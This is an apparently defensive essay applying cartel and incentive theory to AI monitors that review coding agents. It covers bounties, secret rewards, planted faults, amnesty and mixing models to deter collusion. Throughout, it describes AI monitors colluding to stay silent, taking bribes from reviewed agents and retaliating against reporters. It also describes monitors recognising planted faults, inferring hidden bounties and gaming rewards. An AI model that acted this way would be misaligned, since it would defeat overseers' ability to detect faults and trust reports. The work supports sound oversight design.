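Suppose two monitors equally split a side gain of S = 4 points a round, so each gets 2 for staying silent. The company offers the first a bounty of 2 for reporting and the second a bounty of 6. The first gains nothing by reporting, because its bounty is no larger than its share. The second stays silent only if its discount factor δ is at least 1 − 2/6, or 0.67. If each bounty were 4, both monitors would stay silent with a δ of only 0.50, so the unequal bounties make collusion harder without increasing the total offered.

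The monitors can undo this if they can divide the gain unequally. A monitor with bounty Bᵢ stays silent if its share is at least Bᵢ(1 − δ). A division that satisfies everyone therefore exists if

δ ≥ 1 − S/(B₁ + B₂ + … + Bₙ).

For bounties of 2 and 6, this gives a threshold of 0.50, the same as for equal bounties. At that threshold, the first monitor takes 1 point and the second takes 3.

Monitors that cannot pass points to each other might still be able to compensate the second one. With δ = 0.6, they could let it report alone in one round out of six, chosen by a random sequence both can see, and both stay silent in the other rounds. A penalty of more than 2 points for missing a fault that the other monitor reports would stop this, because the first monitor would then do better by reporting too.

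Research on cartels also suggests that differences between firms can hinder collusion. Ivaldi and colleagues argue that a low-cost firm is hard to discipline because it gains more by undercutting and has less to fear from a price war, though its partners can offset this by leaving it a larger share of the market. Compte, Jenny and Rey found in *Capacity Constraints, Mergers and Collusion* (2002) that unequal capacities hinder collusion when the firms' total capacity is limited. A large firm then has a lot to gain by undercutting, and its small rivals cannot produce enough to punish it.

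A weak monitor is also poor at punishing, for a similar reason. Suppose two monitors have S = B = 4, and one of them notices only half of the faults. If the stronger monitor breaks the silence, it keeps collecting the bounty for every fault the weaker one misses. These bounties average 2 points a round, as much as its share of the side gain, so no amount of patience would keep it silent. If the weaker monitor missed only a fifth of the faults, the stronger one would need a discount factor of about 0.63 to stay silent.

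Monitors can also differ in patience, and in theory one impatient monitor is enough to end joint silence. When Keppo and colleagues paired a patient seller with one that cared only about the current round, prices settled 10% above the competitive level, compared with 22% for two patient sellers. With GPT-5-mini, the figures were 36% and 57%. An impatient monitor should do more damage to collusion than an impatient seller, because a seller can compromise on price, while a monitor either reports the fault or doesn't. Under the demand formula, an impatient seller whose rival charges $1.65 earns most by charging about $1.55, which is still above the competitive price of $1.47.

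### When only one monitor's reports are hidden

Keppo and colleagues also hid one seller's past prices from the other, so that only one of the two could check on its rival. Prices ended up only 7% above the competitive level. In the run they describe in detail, the seller with more information undercut the other, as their model predicts. It charged $1.55 while the other, unable to see that price, stayed at $1.60. The effect was again smaller with GPT-5-mini, with prices 42% above the competitive level.

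A company may therefore not need to hide every monitor's reports from the others. Suppose two monitors have S = B = 4, and the second notices only one in ten of the first one's lone reports. The first monitor's critical discount factor then rises from 0.50 to 0.91, and their mutual silence ends once it starts reporting. This works only if the second monitor can't infer the report from held-up batches or missing bonuses.

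### Deals between parties with secrets

Colluders can compensate each other only if they know how much compensation each needs. Laffont and Martimort studied what happens when they do not, in *Collusion Under Asymmetric Information* (1997). Their model, which von Negenborn and Pollrich (2020) also use in *Sweet Lemons*, has a neutral third party propose a deal about what each colluder will report and who will pay whom. The deal has to meet three conditions:

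- each colluder does best by telling the third party the truth about its private information
- each prefers the deal to refusing it
- the payments balance, since the third party has no money to add

Deals that would benefit everyone can fail these conditions. Suppose the company draws a new bounty for each monitor in every batch, either 2 or 6 with equal probability. The monitors share S = 4 points, have a discount factor of 0.6 and can pass points to each other. If they can see both bounties, they can stay silent in three quarters of rounds and report only when both bounties are 6. When only one bounty is 6, the monitor with that bounty needs 3.75 of the 4 points to stay silent.

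If each monitor sees only its own bounty, a monitor with a bounty of 2 can expect 1.13 points from the round's side gain if it reports that bounty honestly, and 1.88 if it claims a bounty of 6. Both monitors would exaggerate, and the arrangement would collapse. Keeping bounties secret raises the discount factor required for this arrangement from 0.57 to 0.67.

Monitors that read the same code have little information that the others lack, so a company that wants information gaps to hinder collusion may have to create them.

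### Secret rewards

Ortner and Chassang (2017), in *Making Corruption Harder*, show how a principal can do so. They are concerned with a monitor that takes bribes from the agent it reviews:

1. The principal draws the monitor's reward at random and tells only the monitor the result. The agent knows the possible rewards and their probabilities.
2. The agent decides whether to misbehave.
3. If it does, it offers the monitor a bribe for staying silent.
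4. The monitor accepts if the bribe is larger than what it expects to lose by staying silent. Otherwise it reports the agent.

The agent must offer a bribe large enough to satisfy a monitor with the highest reward, or offer less and risk a refusal. In Ortner and Chassang's model, the monitor loses its wage if the principal catches it lying. A bounty that the monitor gives up by staying silent has the same effect.

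Suppose a coding agent gains 4 points by submitting faulty code but loses 8 if the monitor reports it. The table shows the agent's best average score from submitting faulty code, where honest work scores zero.

| Monitor's bounty | Average bounty | Agent's best result from faulty code |
|---|---|---|
| 4, known to the agent | 4 | 0 |
| 2 or 6, secret | 4 | −1 |
| 0 or 4, secret | 2 | 0 |

If the monitor's secret bounty is equally likely to be 2 or 6 points, a bribe just above 6 always works but leaves the agent 2 points worse off than honest work. A bribe just above 2 works half the time. The agent gains 2 points if the monitor accepts and loses 4 if the monitor refuses, so it loses 1 point on average. The same secret bounties would deter an agent that stood to gain up to 5 points, whereas a known bounty of 4 deters only gains of up to 4.

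The company could instead keep the same deterrence and halve the average bounty (last row). The best possible distribution, which spreads the bounty over the whole range from 0 to 4, would lower the average to 1.23. Ortner and Chassang find that secret rewards save more than half the cost whenever the penalty for misbehavior is at least twice the gain.

They compare the two-reward version to undercover policing. In an operation called Ampscam, New York police officers posed as electrical inspectors and arrested contractors who tried to bribe them. Contractors could not tell which inspectors would be expensive to corrupt.

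Ortner and Chassang mostly have in mind short encounters, such as visits by inspectors who rotate among many sites. An agent that dealt with the same monitor for a long time could work out the monitor's bounty from the bribes the monitor accepted, so the company should draw a new bounty for each batch.

### When secrecy backfires

Random rewards can make bribery easier when monitors already have private reasons to accept or refuse a bribe. Suppose each monitor is reluctant to lie, to a degree that only it knows. This reluctance is equivalent to losing between 0 and 8 points, on top of the bounty the monitor gives up by lying. The chance that the reluctance is below x points is (x/8)², so strong reluctance is more common than weak reluctance. The coding agent again loses 8 points if the monitor reports it.

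When the agent knows the monitor's bounty is 4, its best bribe saves it 0.15 points on average compared with being reported. When the bounty is secretly either 2 or 6, the saving rises to 0.25. Most monitors with a bounty of 4 already required a larger bribe than the agent would offer, so raising some bounties to 6 adds little protection, while lowering others to 2 lets the agent bribe more monitors. Random bounties would make bribery less profitable if weak reluctance to take bribes were more common than strong reluctance. They also do so, whatever the exact pattern of reluctance, if the agent's best bribe against a fixed bounty is no more than half of what it would lose by being reported.

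A company is unlikely to know how its monitors' reluctance varies. It also cannot judge a new scheme by counting reports before and after, because a fall in reports may mean either that agents misbehave less or that monitors take more bribes. Ortner and Chassang prove that misbehavior can rise or fall whichever way reports move.

Their remedy is to compare monitors with different rewards at the same time. Suppose a company secretly uses bounties of 2, 4 and 6, and the monitors report 10, 16 and 18 faults per thousand batches. If the agents behaved as they do now, an even mix of 2 and 6 would produce 14 reports per thousand, fewer than the 16 from a bounty of 4. The company should therefore move some monitors from 2 and 6 to 4. If the monitors with a bounty of 4 had reported only 12 faults, it should instead move some of them to 2 and 6.

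This test is valid only for small changes, and the company has to let the agents adjust before running it again. It also assumes that each monitor responds only to its own reward, not to the scheme as a whole. For AI monitors, the company should probably count only confirmed reports, since a larger bounty may also produce more false alarms.

### Making every bribe a bad bargain

Von Negenborn and Pollrich go further with a scheme that works whatever private information the parties start with. It randomises the agent's payoff as well as the monitor's. In a version of their example, the agent and the monitor both know that the code is faulty, and each must tell the company whether it is faulty or clean. The agent gains 10 points if both call it clean. If their answers differ, both receive a heavy penalty.

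Before the monitor and the agent answer, the company attaches a bonus to one of the two answers and tells only the monitor which. If both give the bonus answer, the monitor receives 5.5 points and the agent loses 11. If both give the other answer, the monitor loses 5.5 and the agent receives 11. These amounts average to zero.

| Bonus answer | Effect on the monitor of switching to "clean" | Effect on the agent, including its gain of 10 |
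|---|---|---|
| Clean | +11 | −12 |
| Faulty | −11 | +32 |

A bribe below 11 tempts the monitor only when "clean" is the bonus answer, and in that case the agent loses by the lie. A bribe above 11 works in both cases, but it exceeds the agent's average gain of 10. No bribe therefore makes the agent better off. The title refers to the used-car market, where buyers who cannot recognise bad cars ("lemons") may refuse to buy at all.

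The scheme has two weaknesses as a defence against AI collusion. First, it punishes disagreement, so the agent and the monitor might settle on the same lie without any bribe. Von Negenborn and Pollrich acknowledge that they cannot generally rule out other equilibria, including collusive ones. Second, it assumes that bribes cannot depend on the payments the two later receive. An agent that saw its points after each batch could work out which answer had carried the bonus and compensate the monitor in the next round. The company would have to hide the points or reveal only totals over many batches.

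### Mixing models

Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested whether using different models makes collusion harder, since each model might find the others less predictable. The study simulated a market with four sellers, using cheap models from four developers with little or no reasoning: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and a DeepSeek Flash model. Each combination played 20 runs of 200 rounds. When all four sellers used the same model, the average profit gain was 0.79 for Claude, 0.72 for Gemini, 0.24 for DeepSeek and −0.15 for GPT. (As before, 0 means competitive profits and 1 means monopoly profits.) GPT's figure was negative because its prices mostly drifted above the monopoly level, where customers stop buying, not because it competed hard.

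| Mixture | Profit gain | Average for the same models unmixed | Runs in which prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 0.76 | 20 of 20 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 0.48 | 14 of 20 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 0.52 | 16 of 20 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.35 | 0.29 | 1 of 20 |
| Claude and GPT | −0.04 | 0.32 | 3 of 20 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | −0.11 | 0.04 | 2 of 20 |
| All four | 0.02 | 0.40 | 5 of 20 |

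Overall, the mixed markets were not significantly less collusive than the unmixed ones. Only the market with all four models was clearly less collusive than its unmixed counterparts, and Lee cautions that the effects in individual pairings are uncertain. The choice of models seems to matter more than their variety. Gemini always opened at $3.00 and tended to settle at a high price, and its partners settled with it. GPT prevented almost every market it joined from settling.

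These prices did not depend much on punishment. After the first 30 rounds, Gemini sellers lowered their price in the round after a rival undercut them only 22% of the time, and Claude sellers only 18%. When paired with Claude or DeepSeek, Gemini earned less than its partner because the partner usually charged slightly less and Gemini rarely responded. Such models might also rarely retaliate against a monitor that reported alone.

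Other studies also found that mixing language models does little by itself to prevent collusion. Lee reports that in *Institutional AI* (2026), pairs of models from different developers colluded about as much as pairs of the same model. Keppo and colleagues paired their usual 32-billion-parameter model with a version less than half its size, and prices were still 21% above the competitive level. The larger model mostly led and the smaller one followed, although they took more than twice as long to settle. Cahyono's replacements from a different model did not reliably stop collusion either.

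The effect was larger when Keppo and colleagues paired a language model with a different kind of program, one that used Q-learning. Prices never settled and ended up 2% above the competitive level, or 8% if the Q-learning program kept learning. A company could therefore add a conventional code scanner to its monitors. A scanner cannot collude tacitly, but it finds only the kinds of fault its rules cover.

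### One participant that ignores threats

Collusion can also fail if one participant follows whatever has worked best so far. A strategy has no regret if, over many rounds, its average payoff is at most negligibly below what the best fixed choice would have earned. In *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems*, Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan (2025) use such strategies to represent people who set prices by hand in a market of AI agents. In their model, the cheapest of N sellers gets all the customers, and prices lie between 0 and 1.

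They prove that if a seller with no more than the median profit switches from a collusive equilibrium to a no-regret strategy, the market price falls to around (ln N + 1)/N. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. The sellers share a total profit of at most 1, so in a large market a typical seller earns little.
2. Because they started in equilibrium, the seller cannot earn more by switching to a no-regret strategy.
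3. A no-regret seller earns about as much as the best fixed price would have earned. If even that price would have earned little, the other sellers must have been charging low prices most of the time.

This does not always bring prices down to the competitive level. In the most collusive equilibrium that Collina and colleagues construct, the price after one seller switches is still about 0.60 with four sellers and 0.38 with eight. If M sellers switch, with M greater than one, the limit is M/e^(M−1) whatever the others do. This is about 0.41 for three switchers and 0.09 for five.

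The result has two important exceptions. The price can stay close to 1 if the seller with the highest profit is the one that switches, or if the other sellers know about the switch and adapt to it.

These exceptions matter less for monitors. As long as the bounty exceeds a monitor's share of the side gain, the monitor never does worse in a round by reporting, whatever the others do. A no-regret monitor will therefore learn to report, and one report is enough to expose a fault. The other monitors could change this only by making its reports less rewarding, for example by disputing them. This is another reason not to let monitors affect one another's rewards.

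*Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (Deshpande and Jacobson, 2026) provides experimental support from markets in which firms choose how much to produce. Language models kept prices well above the competitive level. Prices returned to that level when the researchers made a few of the largest firms choose their best response to recent market conditions, even though language models still ran the other firms. The researchers had to control the largest firms because those firms have the most influence on the price. If one report is enough to stop a batch, however, any monitor can stop it, so a company could choose whichever monitor it trusts most.

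### The costs of unequal monitors

A monitor that differs from the others may also be worse at the job. Suppose four monitors each catch 80% of faults and flag 5% of clean batches, and the company replaces one with a model from another developer that catches only 50% and flags 20%. If all four are honest and their errors are independent, they still catch more than 99% of faults between them, but the share of clean batches they stop rises from 19% to 31%. If the three original monitors collude, the new one catches half of the faults that would otherwise go unreported. But a reviewed agent that knows the new monitor's weaknesses could choose faults it is likely to miss. Models from different developers also share some errors, which further reduces the new monitor's usefulness.

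Uneven accuracy also makes collusion harder to recognise, because missing an obvious fault is suspicious in a strong monitor but may be an honest error in a weak one. The company needs to know how often each monitor misses faults when that monitor has nothing to gain by staying silent, and should judge each against its own record.

A monitor's reward can be kept secret even if the other agents know the possible bounties and their probabilities, as long as they don't know the current draw. A monitor could quote the line of its instructions stating its bounty, but this would prove little, because a monitor with a different bounty could write the same line. Ortner and Chassang point out that monitors with low rewards gain by pretending to have high ones.

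The greater danger is that agents will find the draw themselves. The agents that attacked Hugging Face tried hard to learn how the test was scored, and a capable reviewed agent might try just as hard to learn a monitor's bounty. The company should store the draws where neither the agents nor the other monitors can reach them. It should also make sure that monitors don't reveal their bounties through their behavior, for instance by writing longer reports when more points are at stake.

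## Rewards for reporting, penalties and planted faults

A company that pays monitors for reports needs to know how much their silence is worth to those they would report, and whether a report is true. Economists worked on both problems long before AI monitors existed.

### The price of silence

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) describes a three-level organisation with a principal, a supervisor and an agent. In one example, a worker makes parts, an engineer inspects a sample and reports how many are faulty, and the owner sees only that the parts have arrived. If the engineer and the worker cannot make secret deals, the owner can pay the engineer a fixed wage, which gives the engineer no reason to lie, and base the worker's pay on the reports.

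If the worker can secretly reward the engineer, the engineer understates the number of faults and the two share the gain. In this extreme example, the owner learns nothing from the engineer, whatever the pay, and would do better not to hire one. Tirole adds that such rewards are usually favours rather than money. Two coding agents that approve each other's work would be trading favours. The engineer becomes useful again if the owner later sees something that depends on quality, such as customer returns, and can tie the engineer's pay to it.

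The simplest remedy is to reward the monitor for reporting with at least as much as the agent would offer for silence. If a coding agent gains 8 points when its faulty code passes, it will give a monitor up to 8 points to stay silent, so the company has to offer a bounty of at least 8. *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1993) showed that punishing the agent more heavily raises the bribe it may offer, and with it the cost of preventing collusion. If the coding agent also lost 4 points when reported, it would give up to 12 for silence, and the bounty would have to rise to 12.

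### A second monitor

Adding a second monitor means the agent must pay more to keep the monitors silent. In *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence* (1996), Kofman and Lawarrée consider two supervisors who both see the truth and can prove it. If their reports differ, the principal rewards the one who told the truth and punishes the other.

The coding agent can now offer each monitor at most 4 of its 8 points. The table shows one monitor's payoff, including any bribe, when the company sets both the bounty and the fine at 5.

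| | The other monitor reports | The other monitor stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Reports the fault | 0 | 5 |
| Takes the bribe and stays silent | −1 | 4 |

Each monitor does better by one point if it reports, whether the other reports or stays silent. Both therefore report, although each would earn more if both stayed silent. The company then pays no bounty, because it owes one only when the other monitor has lied.

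A bounty for reporting works if the monitors meet once. Kofman and Lawarrée note that collusion becomes more likely if the game repeats, and that the principal has to keep the monitors from communicating. With a bribe of 4 and a bounty of 5, two monitors that meet repeatedly can sustain silence if their discount factor δ is at least 0.20. A bounty of 8, the highest reward that Kofman and Lawarrée allow, raises this threshold only to 0.50.

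Two monitors also cost twice as much as one. The company could save money by sending a second monitor to only some of the batches that the first has cleared, and threatening a heavier fine to compensate. Kofman and Lawarrée find that this fails whether the company never tells the monitors which of them is first or always tells them. If both monitors expect to take the bribe, neither expects to pay a fine, so the size of the fine makes no difference.

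Their solution is to tell the second monitor its position only some of the time:

1. A monitor that knows it is second also knows that the first one lied, so it can collect the bounty for certain. It will demand a bribe at least as large as the bounty.
2. The agent does not know what the company told the second monitor. It has to offer an expensive bribe every time or risk a refusal.
3. The first monitor now faces a real chance that the second will expose it, so the fine matters again.

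In the example with 8 points at stake, suppose the company rechecks half the cleared batches and tells the second monitor its position in half of those cases. By Kofman and Lawarrée's conditions, a bounty of 7 and a fine of 18 are then enough to prevent the collusion. Telling an AI monitor its position takes only a line in its instructions, although the monitor might work it out from timestamps or other traces.

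Some monitors would refuse a bribe even with no bounty for reporting it. In *On the optimality of allowing collusion* (1996), Kofman and Lawarrée point out that a principal who cannot tell honest auditors from dishonest ones has to reward both for refusing bribes, which makes preventing collusion costly. This matters less when the rewards are points, which cost the company almost nothing. For AI monitors, the main drawback of large bounties is their effect on behavior.

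### Why a monitor needs something to find

So far we have assumed that monitors learn about the fault without any effort. In practice a monitor has to read the code, and if the agent almost never makes mistakes, that effort is wasted. But once the monitor stops reading, the agent can start cutting corners.

In *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?*, Rahman (2010) uses a restaurant to illustrate the problem. Ann, the owner, hires Bob to compare the cash in the till with the night's bills and report any mismatch. If she pays him a bonus for reporting a mismatch, or for reporting none, he can make that report without counting. A fixed wage gives him no reason to lie, but also no reason to count. Ann's solution is to secretly take money from the till on some nights. She pays Bob on those nights only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none, so he has to count to be sure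 of his wage.

Rahman's general version, which appeared in a journal in 2012, has a worker called Friday and a monitor called Robinson, for whom monitoring costs 1:

1. The principal secretly asks Friday to work with probability μ and to shirk otherwise.
2. Robinson does not know which request Friday received. He can find out by monitoring.
3. If the request was to work, Robinson earns 1/μ for reporting work. If it was to shirk, he earns 1/(1 − μ) for reporting shirking. A wrong report earns nothing.
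4. By monitoring, Robinson earns 2 on average and pays the cost of 1. By guessing, he earns 1 on average whichever answer he gives, and pays nothing. He is therefore just willing to monitor, and slightly higher payments would make him prefer it.

The payment for catching Friday shirking grows as the requests to shirk become rarer. It is 10 if Friday shirks one time in ten and 100 if he shirks one time in a hundred. A principal who cannot pay that much has to ask for shirking more often. Rahman notes that the principal could avoid losing output by asking Friday to do something harmless instead, such as changing the colour of his socks.

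Organisations already run tests like this. Rahman's examples include images of bombs that American airport security superimposes on X-ray screens, wallets of marked money that police investigators dropped near patrol officers, and images with known answers mixed into online workers' tasks.

### How many faults to plant

A company can do the same with planted faults. It puts them into some of the batches, keeps a list of them, and removes them before the code merges.

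Suppose reading a batch properly takes 0.5 points off a monitor's score. The monitor catches 80% of the planted faults when it reads and wrongly flags 5% of clean batches. It earns 4 points for catching a planted fault, loses 4 for missing one, and loses 1 for a false alarm. Real faults are rare enough to ignore. The table gives its average score per batch, before any fixed reward.

| Batches with a planted fault | Reads every batch | Passes everything unread | Flags everything unread |
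|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.43 | −0.20 | −0.75 |
| 10% | −0.31 | −0.40 | −0.50 |
| 20% | −0.06 | −0.80 | 0.00 |

If the company plants faults in 5% of batches, the monitor does best by passing everything. Reading is worthwhile only if the rate is at least 8.5%. Above about 18%, the monitor would do better to flag everything, and the company would have to raise the penalty for false alarms to prevent that. Doubling both the reward for catching a planted fault and the penalty for missing one would halve the minimum planting rate, to 4.3%.

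The same planted faults expose monitors that read the code and stay silent together, much as the outside audit described earlier does. With a fine of 4, a 1 in 16 chance of exposure was enough to stop eight monitors from colluding. Planting faults in 10% of batches gives a higher chance than that, but four very patient monitors could still collude.

Joint silence about a planted fault is also strong evidence of collusion. If four monitors each catch 80% of faults and their errors are independent, all four will miss a given fault by accident only about once in 600 times. Copies of one model would all miss a fault more often, since they tend to make the same mistakes.

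Planted faults can even catch a monitor that never looked for faults. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) distinguishes a deal to misreport what the supervisor found from a deal made before monitoring begins, in which the agent pays the supervisor not to monitor. A monitor that has taken the second kind of deal has no findings to hide, so its transcript won't show it hiding any, but it will miss planted faults as well as real ones.

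Rahman warns that the contract is vulnerable to collusion, because Friday could tell Robinson what the principal had asked him to do. A company avoids this by planting the faults without telling the coding agent. But the agent still knows which faults are its own, so if it can message the monitor, it can point to one of them, and the monitor can safely ignore that fault while reporting the rest.

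### When penalties weaken the auditor

Planted faults also solve a problem that heavier penalties can create. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, a paper from Princeton, model a solver that answers questions and an auditor that decides whether to check the answers. The solver gains Ω from misbehaving, for instance by giving a persuasive wrong answer. It receives r_A if its answer is honest or nobody checks it, and r_M if the auditor catches it misbehaving. It is indifferent between the two when the auditor checks with probability

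Ω / (r_A − r_M).

The auditor earns r_catch for catching a bad answer, pays r_audit for every check, and loses a further r_fp when the answer turns out to be good. It is indifferent about checking when the share of honest answers is

(r_catch − r_audit) / (r_catch + r_fp).

In equilibrium, both conditions hold. If Ω is 2 and the gap between r_A and r_M is 8, the auditor checks 25% of answers. If r_catch is 4 and the other two costs are 1 each, 60% of the answers are honest.

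If the company doubles the gap to 16 by punishing the solver more, the auditor checks only 12.5% of answers, and the share of honest answers stays at 60%. The heavier penalty deters the solver at first, but the auditor then has less to catch and checks less, so the solver's misconduct returns. Raising the auditor's reward, r_catch, to 9 works better, increasing the share of honest answers to 80%.

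Human enforcement has a similar problem. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* builds on an older argument that enforcers may not keep up intense monitoring, because they foresee that strong deterrence will cut their revenue from offenders.

With planted faults, the auditor's reward no longer depends on the solver's misconduct. In the first example, the auditor will check as long as at least 40% of the answers it sees are bad, and planted answers can make up that 40%. If r_catch is 9, they need to make up only 20%.

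Agarwal and colleagues instead use a controller that changes the rewards as the models learn. They point out that models in training may never settle at the equilibrium, since each keeps adjusting to the other. They tested the controller on programming problems with two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a small open model. One copy, the solver, wrote a program or declined to answer. The other, the auditor, could then submit one test that it predicted the program would fail, or let the program pass.

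After each stage of training, the controller scored the pair on new problems and picked one of eight sets of rewards for the next stage, favouring those that had worked well. The pair scored 1 point for a correct program that the auditor did not flag, 0.5 for a wrong program that it caught, 0.1 for a refusal to answer, and −1 for a wrong program that it missed.

| Training method | Share of all samples with a wrong program |
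|---|---|
| Before training | 61.9% |
| Solver trained alone | 62.2% |
| Both trained, simple fixed rewards | 60.8% |
| Both trained, detailed fixed rewards | 59.8% |
| Both trained, changing rewards | 28.6% |

Agarwal and colleagues call these wrong programs hallucinations, and their method produced 52% fewer of them than the best alternative. On a separate set of 400 problems, it produced wrong programs 57% of the time, compared with 84% for the simple fixed rewards. But it also declined to answer far more often there and solved fewer problems overall, so part of the improvement came from answering less. Each method had only one training run.

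The experiment does not measure collusion, because its results do not distinguish between the reasons an auditor might let a wrong program pass. The auditor might have failed to find the mistake, or training might have taught it to keep quiet. The experiment does show that fixed rewards can work badly even when they look sensible, which is a good reason for a company to keep measuring the effects of its bounties after setting them.

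### Amnesty for the first to report

A monitor that has stayed silent for weeks may avoid reporting now because its report could expose its earlier silence. Antitrust authorities face the same problem with cartels. They address it with leniency, which spares the first firm to confess from punishment while the others pay. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* gives the example of a European cartel of truck makers. MAN revealed the cartel and avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion, while the European Commission fined the others €2.93 billion.

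The earlier audit formula assumes that a monitor that reports is not fined for its past collusion. If the bounty and the fine are both 4 points, a fine would cancel the bounty, and four monitors facing a 10% chance of exposure would do better to stay silent, whatever their discount factor.

There is some evidence that leniency works against cartels. Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, analysed 20 years of American cartel cases and found patterns consistent with better detection and deterrence. Brenner found no such evidence for Europe's 1996 leniency programme, but most of the data predate an important revision in 2002. In experiments in which people play the role of firms, such as those of Apesteguia, Dufwenberg and Selten (2007) and Hinloopen and Soetevent (2008), leniency generally leads to fewer cartels, though in some experiments the cartels that still form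 charge higher prices.

Amnesty seems to depend on colluders' fear of getting caught. Marx, Mezzetti and Marshall estimated in 2015 that 80–90% of applications to the US Department of Justice came after it had opened an investigation. A company that offers amnesty but never audits its monitors should therefore expect few confessions. Planting faults for the monitors to find would create a risk of getting caught.

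*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* also describes a rule for pricing programs that Banerjee proposed in 2023. The authority guarantees the revenue of the first program to cut its price, but pays only if the others cut theirs to punish it. If the programs believe the promise, each has a reason to defect first, prices fall to the competitive level, and the authority never has to pay. Similarly, the company could promise to make up whatever a monitor loses if it reports alone and the other monitors start disputing its flags. This proposal has no experimental support yet.

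Dong and colleagues (2017), in *Betrayal, Distrust, and Rationality*, designed a set of contracts for a setting close to AI oversight. A client sends the same computation to two cloud providers and compares the results:

1. Each provider leaves a deposit. If the results differ, a trusted third party repeats the computation, and a provider that cheated loses its deposit to the honest one.
2. The providers could respond with a contract of their own, in which each promises to return the same false result and leaves a deposit that it loses if it breaks the promise.
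3. The client therefore offers a third contract, which protects the first provider to reveal such a deal and rewards it for doing so.

A provider that proposes a deal now has to worry that its partner will accept only to report it. The proof assumes that both providers care about money and reason correctly, which is safer to assume of two companies than of two language models. The third contract is probably the most useful part for AI monitors. A principal should reward a monitor for revealing an offer to collude, even if nobody has yet hidden a fault.

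Colluders may also exploit amnesty. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* warns that agents could take turns colluding and confessing to collect the rewards. Two monitors gain nothing from this if the confessor's reward is no larger than the other's fine. If amnesty covers several cartels at once, firms can form minor cartels just to have something to confess. Similarly, a monitor might get amnesty for hiding a serious fault by revealing a deal to hide trivial ones. The company could limit the amnesty to faults that the monitor discloses.

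### Penalties that follow a fixed rule

A fixed penalty can work without a confession if the principal can measure the misconduct directly. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* describes a simulation by Chica and colleagues (2024), in which Q-learning programs set prices for competing platforms and learned to collude when nobody intervened. The researchers then penalised any program whose price was above the market average. Collusion fell sharply as they raised the penalty, and almost disappeared when it was large.

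These programs recalculate the value of a price after every penalty. A language model that reads about a penalty in its context may respond much less, as Cahyono's colluding pairs did. The rule also depended on a price that anyone could see, but a company cannot see which real faults its monitors have hidden. The company can apply a fixed rule only to faults it knows about, including planted ones, for example by deducting points from every monitor whose own verdict was wrong.

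### False reports

Large bounties encourage monitors to report faults that probably aren't there. With the rewards in the planted-fault example, a monitor gains on average by flagging any batch for which it estimates more than an 11% chance of a planted fault. To raise this threshold to 50%, the company would have to increase the penalty for a false alarm from 1 point to 8. But the monitor sometimes flags clean code by mistake, so it would earn less by reading. To compensate, the company would have to plant faults in about 13% of batches instead of 8.5%.

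Requiring evidence is a better protection. Kofman and Lawarrée assume that a supervisor cannot accuse an innocent agent, and mention framing and blackmail as a separate problem that their model leaves out. For code, a monitor can often supply a test that the program fails, as the auditor did in the Princeton experiment. The company can run the test itself with little effort before it grants a reward. This will not work for every fault. For instance, a monitor that accuses an agent of deception may have only its own reading of a transcript as evidence.

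Rewarding true reports can also lead to collusion. If the agent loses 4 points when a monitor reports it and the monitor earns 9, the agent could insert a fault on purpose, tell the monitor where it is and share the profit of 5. Kofman and Lawarrée rule out a similar deal by capping the reward. The company could instead pay large bounties only for faults it planted itself. The agent's own faults would then earn no large bounty, so there would be no profit to share. The monitor would still have a reason to report real faults as long as it could not tell them from planted ones.

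### Planted faults that monitors recognise

That protection weakens if monitors can spot the planted faults. If they recognise half of them, they can report those, collect the bounties and stay silent about everything else. The company would see its monitors catching at least half of all planted faults, but its chance of exposing their collusion would have halved. To restore a 1 in 16 chance, it would have to plant faults in 1 in 8 batches.

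The monitors may also share what they learn. If the company plants a fault in only one monitor's copy of the code, the monitors can find it by comparing copies, so the company should give them all the same version.

Planted faults are probably harder to recognise as planted if they reuse real faults that an agent made and the company has since corrected, rather than faults invented for a test. The company can check by giving a model a mixture of real and planted faults and asking it to sort them. If the model does much better than chance, the monitors may be able to tell them apart too. The company should also compare how often monitors report planted faults with how often they report real ones of similar difficulty that a human later found. A much higher rate for planted faults would mean that the tests overstate how often monitors report real faults.

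### Retaliation against a monitor that reports

A reviewed agent may be able to punish a monitor that reports it, for instance by disputing its flags or giving it a poor review in return. *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) models this as a game between a principal, an agent and a monitor. The principal decides how often to investigate after each kind of message from the monitor. The agent then commits to a plan of retaliation based on what it can see, including whether it is under investigation. If the principal investigates only after a report, the investigation reveals that the monitor reported.

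The principal can protect the monitor by also investigating when nobody has reported anything. Suppose the agent makes the monitor lose 10 points whenever there is an investigation, and the monitor gets a bounty of 4 points if an investigation confirms its report. The monitor does better by reporting only if the principal investigates unreported batches at least 60% as often as reported ones. If the principal follows up every report, it has to investigate 60% of the other batches too. If it follows up a quarter of reports, chosen at random, it has to investigate only 15% of the other batches, but it leaves more true reports uninvestigated.

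Taking away the agent's means of retaliating would usually take fewer resources. A company can do this more easily with AI agents than an employer can with human staff, because it controls which agents review which, who sees the investigation and whether a dispute affects a monitor's score. Retaliation by other monitors is harder to prevent if they keep working together.

### Training a monitor to hunt for rewards

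Training strengthens whatever behavior earns the reward, which may not be what the company intended. If planted faults have a distinctive style, a monitor trained on them may learn to detect the style rather than the faults. If a human decides which reports are correct, the monitor may learn to write reports that convince humans even if they are wrong. Anthropic's model that wrote disclaimers for an imaginary reviewer had learned a similar habit.

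A monitor that cares strongly about its score will respond to bounties as incentive theory assumes, but it will respond just as strongly to an agent that offers it a better deal, and it has a reason to tamper with the list of planted faults. The theory therefore works best on the monitors that a principal has least reason to trust. If a company's monitor already reports faults without a bounty, training it to want one could easily make it worse.

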